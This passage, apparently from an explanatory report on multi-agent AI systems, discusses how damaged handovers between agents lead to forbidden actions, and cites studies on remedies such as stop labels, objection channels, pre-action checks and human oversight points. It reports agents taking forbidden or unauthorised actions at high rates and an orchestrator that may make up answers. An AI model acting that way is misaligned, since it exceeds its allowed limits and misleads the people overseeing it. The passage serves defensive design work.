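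For requirements that must stop work, Sun and colleagues tested a more specific remedy. They added four items to damaged handovers: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. In a related test, the rate was 81.2 percent without any repair and 73.4 percent when only the missing prerequisite was added. Adding only the stop label reduced it to zero. An instruction such as "Do not book tank 2 until the shift supervisor confirms that the nitrogen equipment is off; book tank 1 meanwhile" is therefore much better than "tank 2 shares a vent pipe".

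Chen and colleagues cite evidence that putting everything into a fixed data format didn't consistently preserve limits better than ordinary prose. They also cite a study in which reminding agents of the original request at every call reduced unauthorised actions. An orchestrator could attach the manager's own words to each brief, which would have preserved the field name in *AppSci-Bench* if those words included it.

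Giving agents a way to object deals with instructions they can tell are wrong. In *RobotUse* (2026), a subagent returns control when it can't make progress without reconsidering its goal or the limits on it. It reports the reason and any unresolved issues, and the main agent can then choose a different goal. Questions about the site should go to a person, because an orchestrator that doesn't know about the pipe may make up an answer.

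Software can make agents read their messages before they act. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), agents for several users placed group food orders. Some agents acted without reading useful information that was already in their messages. Blocking each agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again.

Having a fresh agent try a procedure can expose what its author knew but didn't write down, just as a newcomer's trial can for a human procedure. Skill∞'s separate reviewer serves much the same purpose. A trial with a real contract would have exposed the wrong field names at once. But a fresh agent from the same model family may fill a gap with the same guess, so engineers should also test with an agent from another family and include some cases with known answers. Agents from either family would still miss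 information that their inputs lack, such as nitrogen levels when they have only a calendar.

Recording where each rule came from can help people correct errors that remain in use after the evidence for them has been lost or disproved. An entry in the context file could list the model that wrote the rule, the date, the job that prompted it, the evidence for it and the name of anyone who confirmed it. If a rule were marked "based on one inspection, not confirmed by the crew", later agents could treat it with caution and a person would know what to check. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, engineers can find every rule that relied on it. None of these studies tested whether such notes reduce mistakes, and agents that drop caveats from other text may drop these too.

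Whoever is legally liable, some decisions need a responsible human because no agent has the authority or knowledge to make them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) identifies three places for human judgement in a team of agents: the specifications each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final result. Nobody could have read every message among Martin's 1,000 agents, so the person responsible for them would have to concentrate on standing rules and on the conditions under which work must stop.

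At the plant, the shift supervisor could keep the list of conditions for entering each tank, and the booking software could refuse tank 2 until the supervisor confirmed that the equipment was off. Sun and colleagues found that a similar check just before each action reduced forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 percent, even though the handovers remained damaged. An agent that used the same handover without such a check would still be at risk, so somebody would also have to correct the handover.
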